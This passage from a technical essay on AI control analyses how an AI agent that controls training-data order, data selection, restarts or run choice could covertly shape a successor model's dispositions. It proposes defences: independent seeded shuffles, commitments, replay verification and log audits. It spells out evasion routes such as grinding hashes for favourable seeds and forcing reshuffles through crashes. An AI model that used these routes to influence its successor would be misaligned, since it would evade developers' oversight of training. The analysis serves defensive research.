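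More recent US guidance leaves out the fixed figures. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from the standards agency NIST that asks organisations to look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. (Moskowitz and Kang object to "bandwidth" as a name for capacity, because engineers already use the word for a different property of a channel.)

### What a bit count leaves out

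A large change in behaviour can carry very little information. In the example where the disposition rises from 10 to 30 percent, learning whether a successor has it gives the observer only 0.047 bits about which kind of order the successor had. Most successors in both groups lack the disposition, so the observation rarely reveals much about the order.

A limit on information does restrict behaviour if it is strict enough. When half the successors train in the agent's order and half in random orders, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

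I ≥ 0.72 × (p₁ − p₀)²

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the kind of order and the disposition. To guarantee that the agent could not shift the disposition by more than one percentage point, developers would have to keep that information below about 0.00007 bits per successor. A limit of one bit guarantees nothing. One bit is enough for every successor to have the disposition under one order and none to have it under the other.

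One bit of ordering can determine a model's disposition if training could lead to either of two outcomes, because the order only has to select one, not describe it. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, for example, placing the poisoned examples at the beginning rather than the end could determine whether a backdoor lasted. That choice is one bit, while the text of the examples, which supplied the backdoor, contained far more information. Similarly, an agent that picks one of 16 finished runs adds at most four bits, even though each run is already a complete model.

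An order can also change behaviour without carrying any message. If an agent always sorts its batches by source, and everyone knows it, the order has zero entropy because nobody learns anything by seeing it. It could still shift every successor's behaviour in the same way.

An ordering can take many bits to specify without helping a model learn. In LeDoux's experiment with addition modulo 9,973, specifying one fresh shuffle of the 300,000 training pairs would take about 5 million bits, yet the model trained on such shuffles never learned the task. Choosing the stride of 99, which produced the frequency 101, from all strides between 1 and 9,972 takes only about 13 bits. LeDoux's figure of 85 percent for ordering's share of the gradient cannot be converted into bits.

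An agent could encode a paragraph of instructions in the order of 1,000 training batches, but the successor would not learn the instructions, because the update rule does not decode the order.

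## Whether an ordering can instil a chosen disposition

Searches of the preprint archive arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no experiment that gave a language model a specified disposition by changing only the order of its batches. (The searches did not cover blogs or news, so an informal result may exist.) Any argument that an agent could do this therefore has to combine results from separate experiments. The agent would need to predict how an order changes behaviour, and the approved batches would need to contain something that pushes the model towards the disposition. The effect would then have to survive later training.

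### Predicting what an order will do

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from Yang and colleagues, whose method uses one saved training run to estimate the result of training in a new order. They tested it on a model with 636 million weights, using between 8 and 256 batches. For each number of batches, they tried ten random orders and compared the predicted perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss) with the actual value after training in that order.

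Across the twelve tests, the method's average error ranged from 41 to 80 percent of the error from guessing at random between the lowest and highest true values. Random guessing is easy to beat, because if the true values were spread evenly across that range, always guessing the middle would cut the error to 75 percent. The method did worse than that in four of the tests.

The estimates were still good enough to guide a search. With 256 batches, the best order found gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. So searching over orders of sealed batches can improve a chosen score, at least in a small model. To score a disposition instead, LeDoux suggests writing a loss on sample answers and looking for orders whose extra push on the weights lines up with that loss's gradient, but reports no results from this approach.

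The estimates also assume that the new run starts from the same weights as the saved one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that an order's effect carries over to other starting weights in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave many pretrained models, each with a billion weights, the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the correlation of these rates between pairs of models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

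| What the two models shared in pretraining | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One finished run | 0.985 |
| Data, starting weights and order, but in separate runs | 0.844 |
| Data and order | 0.822 |
| Data and starting weights | 0.822 |
| Data only | 0.823 |

Models that shared a data order but not starting weights agreed no more closely than models that shared only the data. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and the same order increased agreement only a little, because tiny rounding differences in graphics processors make the runs diverge. An agent therefore could not have used one of these orders to choose which jailbreaks the next model would resist.

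These orders were random, however. LeDoux's stride arrangement produced the frequency 101 from every starting point tested, so a strongly structured order may have repeatable effects that a random one lacks. But that arrangement also regrouped the examples, so the order alone may not explain the result.

An agent might instead hope that training has several minima with different dispositions, and that a small change decides which one the model reaches. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested a similar idea on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The researchers tried different learning schedules on one such task to reach other minima, but found no strong run that behaved better in general while learning the task equally well. They tested only one task and varied the schedule rather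 than the order, but the result suggests that alternative dispositions may be hard to reach.

### Finding a push in approved data

Ordinary data can contain examples that push a model towards an unrelated trait. Shumailov and colleagues built their image backdoor by searching for natural images whose gradients resembled those of images with the trigger. They used 80 such batches, but three to five were enough for most models.

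Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, do something comparable for language models. They start from a standard kind of fine-tuning data, in which each question x comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. They give each example the score

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

where p is the probability that a teacher model gives an answer and s is an instruction to have some trait. The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher lean further towards the preferred answer. Models trained on a subset chosen this way took on particular preferences, a different persona, or a habit of replying in a language that the data did not contain.

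The selected data also worked on models with other architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) trained five models on data selected this way, four of them unrelated to the teacher, and found that they showed more of the trait than models trained on a random subset.

Selection works by leaving out examples that push against the chosen trait, but the agent with sealed batches has to use them all. Suppose 500 of its batches each push the trait up by one unit and 500 push it down by one. If the effects never fade, they cancel in any order. If each step multiplies earlier effects by 0.99, the agent can put the downward batches first and the upward ones last, and the trait ends about 99 units up. A random order would typically leave it within about 7 units of zero. Dropping the downward batches would also give about 99 units, so in this case ordering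 works as well as selection.

The example depends on batches that differ clearly from one another, and large batches filled at random do not. The data must also be relevant to the trait. In an experiment with eight batches, Yang and colleagues found that text resembling the test data helped more when it came later, while unrelated text had little or no consistent effect wherever they put it.

### Surviving later training

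The agent gains from putting its favoured batches last because the effect of earlier batches fades, but its gain also fades with further training. After another 500 steps on neutral data, less than one of the 99 units would remain. An agent therefore needs either to act near the end of all training or to move the model to a state that later training does not reverse.

Some dispositions last through later training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of language models for social stereotypes. In a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply during roughly the first 7 percent of pretraining. Overall bias then stayed fairly stable through midtraining and the later stages, although some types shifted a little.

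The biases tended to follow how often words occurred together in the training text, and models with different seeds developed them in much the same way. A stereotype supported by thousands of documents will probably resist both later fine-tuning and a change of order. An effect that depended on one particular order would lack that support, so these results may not favour an agent that controls the early batches.

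A difference can also stay hidden and appear later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that ended on different text. After identical fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests about equally often, but a further round of identical training reduced their refusals by different amounts. The branches differed in content and not just in order. Still, a delayed effect of this kind would make the agent's task harder, because it would have to predict the outcome of training that it may know nothing about.

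### A teacher rewarded for its student's progress

A harmful order might also arise without a deliberate sender if developers reward a teacher model for its student's progress, because this favours orders that make the student learn faster. LeDoux points out that reviewers would find nothing wrong with the examples and the usual measures of training would improve, so the teacher would appear to be a good one. But the order would also affect which features the student formed. LeDoux thinks some production systems probably already meet the conditions for this.

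The pressure towards faster learning is plausible, since both GraB and the search by Yang and colleagues found orders that helped training, but it may not be strong. The teacher's reward arrives only after a student has trained, and chance differences between students can easily hide a small gain from order. A teacher that can also write or choose examples has other ways to help the student, and these may well work better. LeDoux's main evidence that useful orders are easy to find is the success of the fixed random shuffle, which depended on a forgiving task and on repetition.

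The experiment does not show a lasting preference in the student. The stride model built its solution around the frequency 101, while the model with the fixed random shuffle began with 2,205. Both learned to add almost perfectly, so the order changed how the networks worked but hardly changed their answers. A reward for accuracy would therefore not favour either frequency. A reward for fast learning would spread the teacher's own preferences only if the orders that taught fastest also instilled them.

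The argument is stronger if the reward depends on the disposition. Suppose a copy of the teacher grades the student and gives higher marks to answers that match its own preferences. Training would then favour any order or choice of content that instilled those preferences, and the grading would be a more obvious thing to fix than the order.

LeDoux expects the effect to compound over generations of teachers. That would require each student to inherit its teacher's way of ordering data, which the experiment does not test. Without inheritance, every new teacher would have to learn the skill again. LeDoux leaves open whether one order could steer a chosen feature in a large model learning thousands of features at once.

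### Influence through content

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that models can pass on preferences through the content of training data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues saw this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models with public weights.

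Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their tests the effect was strongest when the rank, a setting that determines the size of the addition, was intermediate (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9 percent when the test left them out.

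The word "artifact" in the title is probably too strong, because the trait passes to a student under full fine-tuning if the learning rate suits the method and there are far more examples. But the sensitivity to context is still an obstacle for a sender that does not know how people will use the successor.

Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the numbers influenced the strength of the effect much more than the seed used to train the student. The particular numbers the teacher generated therefore mattered more than the randomness in the student's training, which normally includes the order of the examples.

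Ordinary text can carry a trait further than numbers can. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues told a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to love a certain animal, had it answer general instructions, and used another model to filter out any mention of the animal. They then picked the answers whose probability the order had raised most above the model's normal behaviour. Training a smaller Qwen model on these answers passed on the preference more strongly than training it on a random sample. The same selection had no effect for number lists passed between the two models. The influence was also less well hidden in the text, because it partly followed patterns that a careful reader might recognise.

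In another of their experiments, the sender influenced training without writing any of the text. The student wrote its own answers to 50 harmless-looking English prompts, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of a sender instructed to reply in Hindi. The researchers blocked every Hindi token from the sender's probabilities. After training on prompts chosen for their influence, a Llama student answered 83 percent of new English questions in Hindi, compared with 44 percent after random prompts and none after those that scored lowest for influence.

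Shah and colleagues call their results an upper bound on intentional influence, because current models do not seem able to recognise their most influential outputs unaided while writing them. An agent in a training pipeline might not need that ability, because the score requires only two probability calculations per example, which it could run as ordinary code if it had access to the model.

An agent that can write or select training data therefore has little reason to rely on order. It might also use order to place its planted examples where later training will not weaken their effect. It would have reason to use order alone only if reviewers have fixed the text, the selection and the batches, or if it expects them to examine the data closely but ignore the sequence. It would then be replacing a method that researchers have shown to work with one that they have not. Accidental influence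 through order does not depend on the agent's reasons, so the strength of the content channel does not make it less likely.

### Choosing among finished runs

The simplest way to get a successor with a chosen trait is to train several, test them and keep the one that shows the trait most strongly. This doesn't require a theory of how order affects the successor. Keeping one of k runs conveys at most log₂ k bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten runs and 6.6 for a hundred.

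How far a trait moves when the run with the most of it is selected depends on how much the runs differ. If the trait is normally distributed across runs, the highest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred about 2.51. Going from ten runs to a hundred therefore adds less than one standard deviation.

Two studies allow a rough estimate in real units. Yahia and colleagues measured the stereotype scores of ten models with 410 million weights that differed only in their seed. Chang and colleagues measured how often models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The seed in their safety training controlled only the order of the examples, and it accounted for 19 percent of the variance in failure rate between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32 percent and the choice of pretraining data for 49 percent. Given the overall spread they report,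 the standard deviation due to the safety-training seed is about 2.1 percentage points.

| Trait and what varied | Standard deviation (points) | Average gain, best of 10 | Average gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score on the CrowS-Pairs test, pretraining seed | 1.21 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Stereotype score on the StereoSet test, pretraining seed | 0.84 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Failure to refuse jailbreaks, order of safety training | about 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
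| Failure to refuse jailbreaks, pretraining run and safety training | 3.44 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

The figure for safety-training order is some of the best evidence that shuffling examples can change how often a model refuses. It probably overstates the effect of order alone, because the runs also differ in rounding and shuffling changes which examples share a batch. The shift is also small. By the judge model's count, the models failed to refuse about 53 percent of the time on average.

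Narrower traits can vary more between seeds. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance had a range of 19.44 points across the ten seeds, compared with 3.94 points for the whole CrowS-Pairs test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in cognitive biases among models fine-tuned with three seeds on the same data. The normal curve may also understate the extremes, since *PolyPythias* found a few outliers among its fifty runs.

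However, an agent that picks the highest test score may not get the strongest disposition. Yahia and colleagues found that the least biased seed on one test was not the least biased on the other, and that the ranking of seeds kept changing during training. They concluded that choosing a seed was unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce bias. An agent trying to increase bias would face the same difficulty. If the correlation between a test and the disposition were 0.3, choosing the highest scorer of ten would raise the disposition by only about 0.46 standard deviations on average.

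Choosing works much better for a trait that some runs have clearly and others lack. If a share p₀ of runs have it, the chance that at least one of k runs does is

1 − (1 − p₀)ᵏ

If p₀ is 10 percent, an agent that trains ten models and can recognise the trait has a 65 percent chance of having a successor with the trait to supply. Emergent misalignment may sometimes allow this kind of selection. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two. The misalignment also appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so an agent could sometimes get or avoid it by choosing which checkpoint from a single run to keep.

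Repeating runs will not produce a trait that never arises by chance, and loyalty to a particular earlier system is probably such a trait unless something in the data encourages it. Few developers would pay for an agent to pretrain ten large models and discard nine, but repeating a short fine-tuning run is routine. Fable 5 and Sol already did this to raise their scores in Epoch AI's test, and an agent could do the same with any trait it could measure.

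## Closing the channel and what remains open

Developers can close the ordering channel completely by freezing the training data and then having a party independent of the agent shuffle it randomly. This is a simple case of Lampson's masking, and it takes little extra work because training programs normally shuffle their data anyway. The difficulties are keeping the agent from influencing the shuffle and dealing with the decisions that shuffling does not affect.

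### An independent shuffle

Suppose the contents of the 1,000 batches are final, and someone the agent cannot influence draws one of the 1000! orders, each equally likely. Let M be any message or preference the agent would like to pass on, O the order, and W the successor's final weights. Then, for every message m and order o,

P(O = o | M = m) = 1/1000! = P(O = o), so I(M;O) = 0

I(M;W) ≤ I(M;O) = 0

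The first line holds because the order is drawn independently of the message. The second is the data-processing inequality, which applies because the agent could influence the weights only through the order. The successor is therefore like any other model trained in a random order, so p₁ equals p₀.

This proof requires no assumptions about the learning rate, the model's size or the agent's skill at predicting an order's effects. It also rules out short messages, which a limit on capacity might allow.

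The order of the training examples still affects the model after shuffling. As LeDoux puts it, shuffling leaves the channel open but fills it with noise. Shuffling also doesn't remove slanted text from any examples the agent wrote.

Gligor describes a similar remedy for a channel in Unix, which numbers running programs in sequence. A sender can signal by either starting programs or not starting them, because the receiver can see how far the numbers have advanced. If the system instead picks unused numbers at random, the channel can become negligible with almost no loss of performance.

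### Why a known seed is not enough

An agent that knows the seed in advance can work around the shuffle. Suppose the shuffle moves the third batch on the list to first place, the first to second and the second to third. An agent that wants the order A, B, C can submit the list B, C, A. This also works for 1,000 batches, since the agent can compute where the shuffle will send each position. The data and the list must therefore be final before anyone knows the seed.

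Even a secret seed usually becomes known later, when people check the run. If the agent arranged the original list, a reader with the seed and the training log could then undo the shuffle and recover up to 8,529 bits. The successor would not receive this message, but a later agent might. Developers can prevent this by sorting the batches into a standard order before the shuffle, for example by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files' contents.

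Hashes also let developers prove that they froze the data before the draw. They hash the batch list, the code and the settings together and publish the result beforehand. This commits them to those files without revealing the contents.

Using that published hash as the seed would be convenient, but it would let an agent that prepares the files search for a favourable seed. The agent could change an unimportant detail, such as a comment in the code, compute the new hash and repeat. A million attempts would let it choose among a million orders, which is about 20 bits of control.

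Public randomness prevents this search. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The developers publish their hash, name a beacon value due an hour later, and compute the seed from both. Nobody could have known the seed when the data were frozen, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards.

Alternatively, the independent party can choose a secret number, publish a commitment to it before the freeze, and reveal it afterwards. The commitment stops the party from changing the number to suit the data. The party could still refuse to reveal the number if it disliked the resulting order, so the developers need a rule for that case. They also have to trust that the party has not told the agent the number.

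Restarts can undo all of this if each one brings a fresh shuffle, because an agent that can cancel runs can keep reshuffling until it gets a result it likes. With p₀ at 10 percent, one shuffle gives it a 10 percent chance of a successor with the disposition, and four shuffles give it 34 percent, provided it can recognise the disposition in time. A restarted run should therefore resume from its checkpoint with the remaining batches in their original order. If a new shuffle is unavoidable, a limit of four shuffles in total caps the agent's choice at 2 bits.

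### What a perfect shuffle leaves open

Shuffling sealed batches controls only their order. An agent with wider permissions can still make the decisions in this table, and each remedy has a drawback.

| Decision | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of examples | People set the rules for inclusion, and a fixed program applies them before the freeze | Faulty data found later stay in, or the team must freeze and shuffle again |
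| Source proportions | Fix the number of tokens from each source | The team cannot adjust the mix in response to early results |
| Batch composition | Shuffle single examples before forming batches | More padding, and so slower training |
| Order of stages | People set the stages, and the program shuffles within each | The agent cannot improve the plan during the run |
| Learning-rate schedule | Fix the rate for every step before the seed is known | Nobody can lower the rate if training becomes unstable |
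| Stopping point | Fix the number of steps | The run may continue after it has stopped improving |
| Choice among runs | Register every run, and choose by a fixed rule or at random | The developers may have to keep a worse model |

The shuffle makes some of these decisions less useful to the agent. In the earlier example with two data sources, the source that came first received about 70 percent of the summed learning rate, although it supplied half the tokens. If the program shuffles the two sources together, each receives half on average. But an agent that sets the learning-rate schedule after seeing the order could still raise the rate for the batches it favours, so the schedule belongs in the frozen settings.

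Stopping early is also less useful after a shuffle, because the agent can no longer put the batches it wants to exclude at the end. It could still watch the successor and stop when some trait was strong. With 1,000 possible stopping points, that choice carries about 10 bits.

Choosing at random among finished runs removes the agent's gain entirely. Developers find it more attractive to choose the run with the best capability score, which shifts a disposition in the successor only to the extent that the disposition correlates with the score. This second method works only if the agent cannot tamper with the scores.

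### What developers lose without planned orders

The strictest policy would shuffle all the data for a run together. In a run like Olmo 3's, that would spread the 100 billion midtraining tokens through 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, so midtraining data would make up less than 2 percent of a typical batch. The developers would lose the concentrated final stage that midtraining is meant to provide.

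A ban on planning the placement of training text might also reduce safety, because it would take a useful tool from developers as well as from the agent. Experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues suggest that the placement of text about good behaviour can affect how much a model learns from it.

LeDoux argues that random shuffling became standard because it makes training predictable and proofs easier, and that nobody had shown it to be the best way to learn. If better orders can greatly speed up the training of large language models, shuffling will make training much slower than it could be. So far the evidence for large gains comes mainly from modular arithmetic with repeated orders, so shuffling within a stage probably loses little.

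Shuffling within stages that people have planned therefore seems better than a ban. The agent may still propose a plan, but the developers have to judge how it will affect behaviour as well as loss. Letting the agent pick from eight approved plans would limit its choice to 3 bits, but even one bit can be enough to decide whether the successor has a disposition.

Developers who want to order the examples within a stage so that training is faster could run GraB as a fixed program. The gradients would then determine the order, and the agent could not choose it directly. However, the proof for the random shuffle would no longer apply, because GraB's balanced order is not random. That order could have a consistent side effect on the successor, and an agent that influenced the gradients could influence the order.

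### Noisy clocks and shared hardware

Computer security has several decades of experience with defences that do not completely close a covert channel. One of the best documented is fuzzy time, a set of techniques that make every clock available to a program noisy (Hu, 1992). Digital Equipment Corporation built it into the VAX security kernel, a system for running several virtual machines securely on one computer.

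The main threat was a channel through the memory bus, the shared connection between processors and memory. The sender flooded the bus with requests to signal a 1 and stayed quiet to signal a 0, while the receiver timed its own requests. According to Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, this could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. Fuzzy time delivered clock ticks and other events at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, so the receiver could take only about 50 readings per second, at times unknown to the sender.

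Hu's team reported that less than 10 bits per second remained. But Gray points out that they got this figure by writing an attack and measuring its speed, which gives only a lower bound on the capacity. *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) used a mathematical model with the same average interval and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, although this may not be the channel that Hu's team tested. A failed attempt to influence a successor through order likewise doesn't give an upper bound on what an agent could do.

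Fuzzy time used about 5 to 6 percent of the processor's time in tests. It also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the designers accepted a weaker random number generator to get them. Gray warns that an attacker who can predict the random intervals, or work them out later, defeats much of the protection. A shuffle with a known seed has the same weakness, but good randomness is much easier to supply for it. Shuffling 1,000 batches uniformly takes about 8,529 random bits, which fuzzy time would use in about six seconds.

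Gray's alternative, probabilistic partitioning, switches the bus at random between two modes. In one, processors compete for the bus as usual. In the other, they take fixed turns, and the channel has no capacity. The capacity rises almost in proportion to the share of time spent competing, up to just under 700 bits per second in Gray's example. Fixed turns are slower because a processor cannot use the turns that others leave idle. By setting the share of time spent in each mode, the designer can trade speed for security precisely, or close the channel completely.

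Developers could apply the same idea to training. Suppose they use the agent's order with probability r and an independent shuffle otherwise, without letting the agent know which. The share of successors with the disposition becomes

p₀ + r(p₁ − p₀)

If p₀ is 10 percent, p₁ is 30 percent and r is a quarter, the share is 15 percent. The developers keep about a quarter of any benefit from the agent's planning but also accept a quarter of its influence. They can also use the shuffled runs as a baseline for the others.

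### Buffers, schedules and separation

The US Naval Research Laboratory's pump deals with a different problem. When a low-security program sends data to a high-security one, it needs an acknowledgement that each message arrived, and the high-security program can leak secrets by varying how long it takes to acknowledge. The pump, described in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), is a trusted buffer between the two programs that stores the messages and sends the acknowledgements itself.

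The pump delays each acknowledgement by a random time, whose average follows the high-security program's recent speed. The delay has no fixed maximum, because a sender could wait longer than any maximum and get a signal through without noise. For a buffer that holds n messages, Kang and Moskowitz put the covert channel's worst-case capacity below 1/n of the capacity of an ordinary link, so a buffer of 100 would cut it at least a hundredfold. They derived this bound by analysing several strategies a sender might try, and planned to refine it with simulations. Honest programs would see almost no slowdown.

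A buffer of this kind could hide how quickly an agent supplies batches to asynchronous training, but it would not hide their order if it passed them on as they arrived. Even if a trusted program drew batches from the buffer at random, it could not draw a batch before the agent had added it, so the agent would keep some control over the order. To remove that control, the program would have to wait until every batch was in the buffer before drawing any.

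*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general method, which delays a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing can carry. The limit can be set at any level, but stricter limits slow the system more. In the predictive version, the system releases outputs on a schedule, and their timing reveals something new only when an output isn't ready at its scheduled time.

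Training jobs could follow a similar rule, with fixed times for starting, saving and stopping, so that an agent could control timing only through exceptions to the schedule. An agent that can interrupt a job at exactly five of 1,000 steps can choose among about 8 trillion patterns, enough to encode about 43 bits. If no interruptions are allowed, it can't encode any bits this way.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes a design meant to remove the sharing that makes timing channels possible. The design builds on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers had already proved that it has no covert storage channels within the machine state the kernel handles. Each security domain gets its own part of the shared cache (fast memory that holds recently used data) and its own copy of the kernel. If domains must take turns using something, the system clears it between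 turns.

Clearing a cache can itself leak information, because it takes longer when a program has changed more of the cached data. The kernel therefore has to make every clearing take as long as the slowest possible one. Safeguards in a training pipeline need the same care. For instance, if the pipeline reshuffled the training data after every crash, an agent able to cause crashes could choose the order of the data by forcing new shuffles until it got one it wanted.

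Ge and colleagues report that time protection removes timing channels with little overhead, within the limits of the hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that even under the most restrictive policy, the processors of the time lacked the mechanisms to close the channels completely. Ge and colleagues also insist that the operating system must enforce the protection without relying on the programs it confines. Similarly, in training, a trusted data loader should apply the data order, rather than a script written by the agent.

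### Why practical systems keep some channel

Moskowitz and Kang argue that many practical systems can never eliminate covert channels, because reliability and speed depend on the same signals that leak information. In one of their examples, a low-security program has a high-security payroll program calculate a worker's pay, then resets the hours worked to zero. The payroll program has to report when it has finished, or the low-security program might reset the hours before the payroll program has read them. But the payroll program can leak information by varying when it sends that report. Saving old versions of the record helps only until the system deletes them to free space.

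Adding noise also has a drawback. In one example, a database accepts an update only if every user agrees, so one user can signal a 1 by refusing. The system can hide these refusals by adding random ones. For 15 users, the table shows how a higher rate of random refusal affects the channel's capacity, calculated with the standard formula, and how it affects an honest user.

| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts before an update succeeds |
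|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Closing the channel in the order of frozen batches does not make training less reliable, because the training program can follow a random order without any acknowledgement or advice from the agent. Reliability can suffer when developers remove the agent from decisions about restarts, stopping points and unstable learning rates, since somebody has to respond when a machine fails or the loss jumps. If the agent does so, its responses give it some influence. Developers can reduce that influence with fixed rules, but these work badly for failures that nobody foresaw.

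How much remaining influence is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Gligor's guide acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the standard US limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. At 0.1 bits per second, a spy could steal a 64-bit encryption key in less than 11 minutes. But a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in a system holding thousands of large satellite images, because leaking 18 of them would take an hour. A disposition is more like the key, since a few well-placed bits may be enough to pass it on.

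### Checking that a run followed its declared order

An independent shuffle protects the successor only if the training program uses it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, a procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a given set of weights. The paper's methods include a way for the trainer to commit to a random seed in advance and a test for whether a model trained on a particular example. The test relies on the tendency of models to temporarily overfit recent examples.

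The most direct check is to replay part of the run. The verifier starts from a checkpoint saved by the trainer, trains on the declared batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the run has 100 segments and the agent rearranged all of them, almost any replay should reveal a mismatch. If it changed only the last segment, replaying ten segments at random would find the change one time in ten. The verifier should always replay the end of the run, because the effects of late batches have the least time to fade.

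Replays are difficult because graphics processors do not always give the same result twice. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. A processor that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may group them differently each time, and the differences can grow over a long run. Chang and colleagues' repeated runs diverged for this reason.

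A verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which could hide a change of order. In the earlier example with a single weight, swapping batches A and B changes the final weight by only 0.01. If honest replays can differ by 0.02, a verifier who compares only the final weights will miss the swap. A verifier who also has the checkpoint between the two batches will catch it, because the weights differ by 0.10 at that point.

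Frequent checkpoints take a lot of storage. For a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, saving a checkpoint after each of 1,000 batches would take 14 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's records. Saving only a hash of each checkpoint would take almost no space, but the training would then have to be repeated exactly, because hashes can't show whether two results are close.

Training can be repeated exactly in at least some cases. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with extra precision and then round. Where two machines might round a number differently, the trainer recorded whether it rounded up or down, and the verifier did the same. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia processor, for an image classifier and for a GPT-2 language model with 117 million weights.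 Both models are far smaller than current frontier models.

*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) fixes the order of arithmetic operations so that different hardware gives identical results. Several parties run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to a single operation and recomputes only that. The referee does little computation, but the developers must pay for at least two full runs, and the method works only if at least one party is honest.

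Even a perfect replay would not show whether the order was random or chosen by the agent, so the verifier also has to check the published hash, the source of the seed and the number of restarts.

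## Auditing a run for a signal in its order

If developers have already let an agent choose the order of the training data, or have only been told that an independent party shuffled it, an auditor can still examine the record of the sequence and retrain part of the model to find out whether the order made a difference.

### Keeping a reliable record

A useful log lists the examples in every batch, in the order the training program used them, and notes every restart. The planned order is not enough because, with an ordinary data loader, changing the number of machines changes the order of the batches, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose data order depends only on a seed and the lists of files, whatever machines run the job. They also published a hash for each step, so anyone can replay any step on ordinary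 hardware and check that the result matches exactly. This made training about five times slower than with optimised software.

A log also needs protection against later changes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes storing the example numbers for each step in a hash tree, which combines the hashes of many records into one. The trainer signs that hash, and any later change to the log would produce a different one. Under *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training, the seeds and the data order are public before training starts, so a committee can rebuild the batch schedule. But the committee adds no randomness of its own, so publishing the order in advance does not show that it was random.

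Even carefully kept public records have gaps. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* left out one of the PolyPythias seeds because the released data lacked that seed's training indices.

Choi and colleagues' test for recent examples lets an auditor roughly check a log against saved checkpoints without retraining. It measures how much lower a model's loss is on a training example than on text the model has never trained on. The gap is usually largest just after the model trains on the example, so each checkpoint should have its largest gap on the data that the log places just before it. When run on 1 percent of the data, this check and the one on the seed together add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training.

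This test can only place an example in a segment between two checkpoints. In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. An agent could rearrange the 1,000 batches within a segment, log a false order for them, and still pass the test. The effect also seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and an auditor would most like to check the order.

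### Comparing the log with a random shuffle

If the seed and the shuffling program survive, the auditor can recompute the order exactly and needs no statistics. The auditor still needs to know who chose the seed. Choi and colleagues derive it from the hashes of the data and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. This lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data, but it also lets the trainer choose among about 4 billion orders.

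If only the sequence survives, the auditor can look for patterns that a random shuffle would rarely produce. For example, the auditor could sort the 1,000 approved batches from least code to most, then count the pairs that appear in the opposite order in the log. A uniform shuffle reverses 249,750 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,270. A count of 200,000 would be overwhelming evidence that batches with more code tended to come later.

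An auditor has to test the order of a run's data against the kind of shuffle that the developers say they used. OPEN-1B's program shuffles the files from each source and then the documents within each file, so documents from one file stay close together. That order would fail a test against a uniform shuffle of all the documents, even though nobody arranged it by hand.

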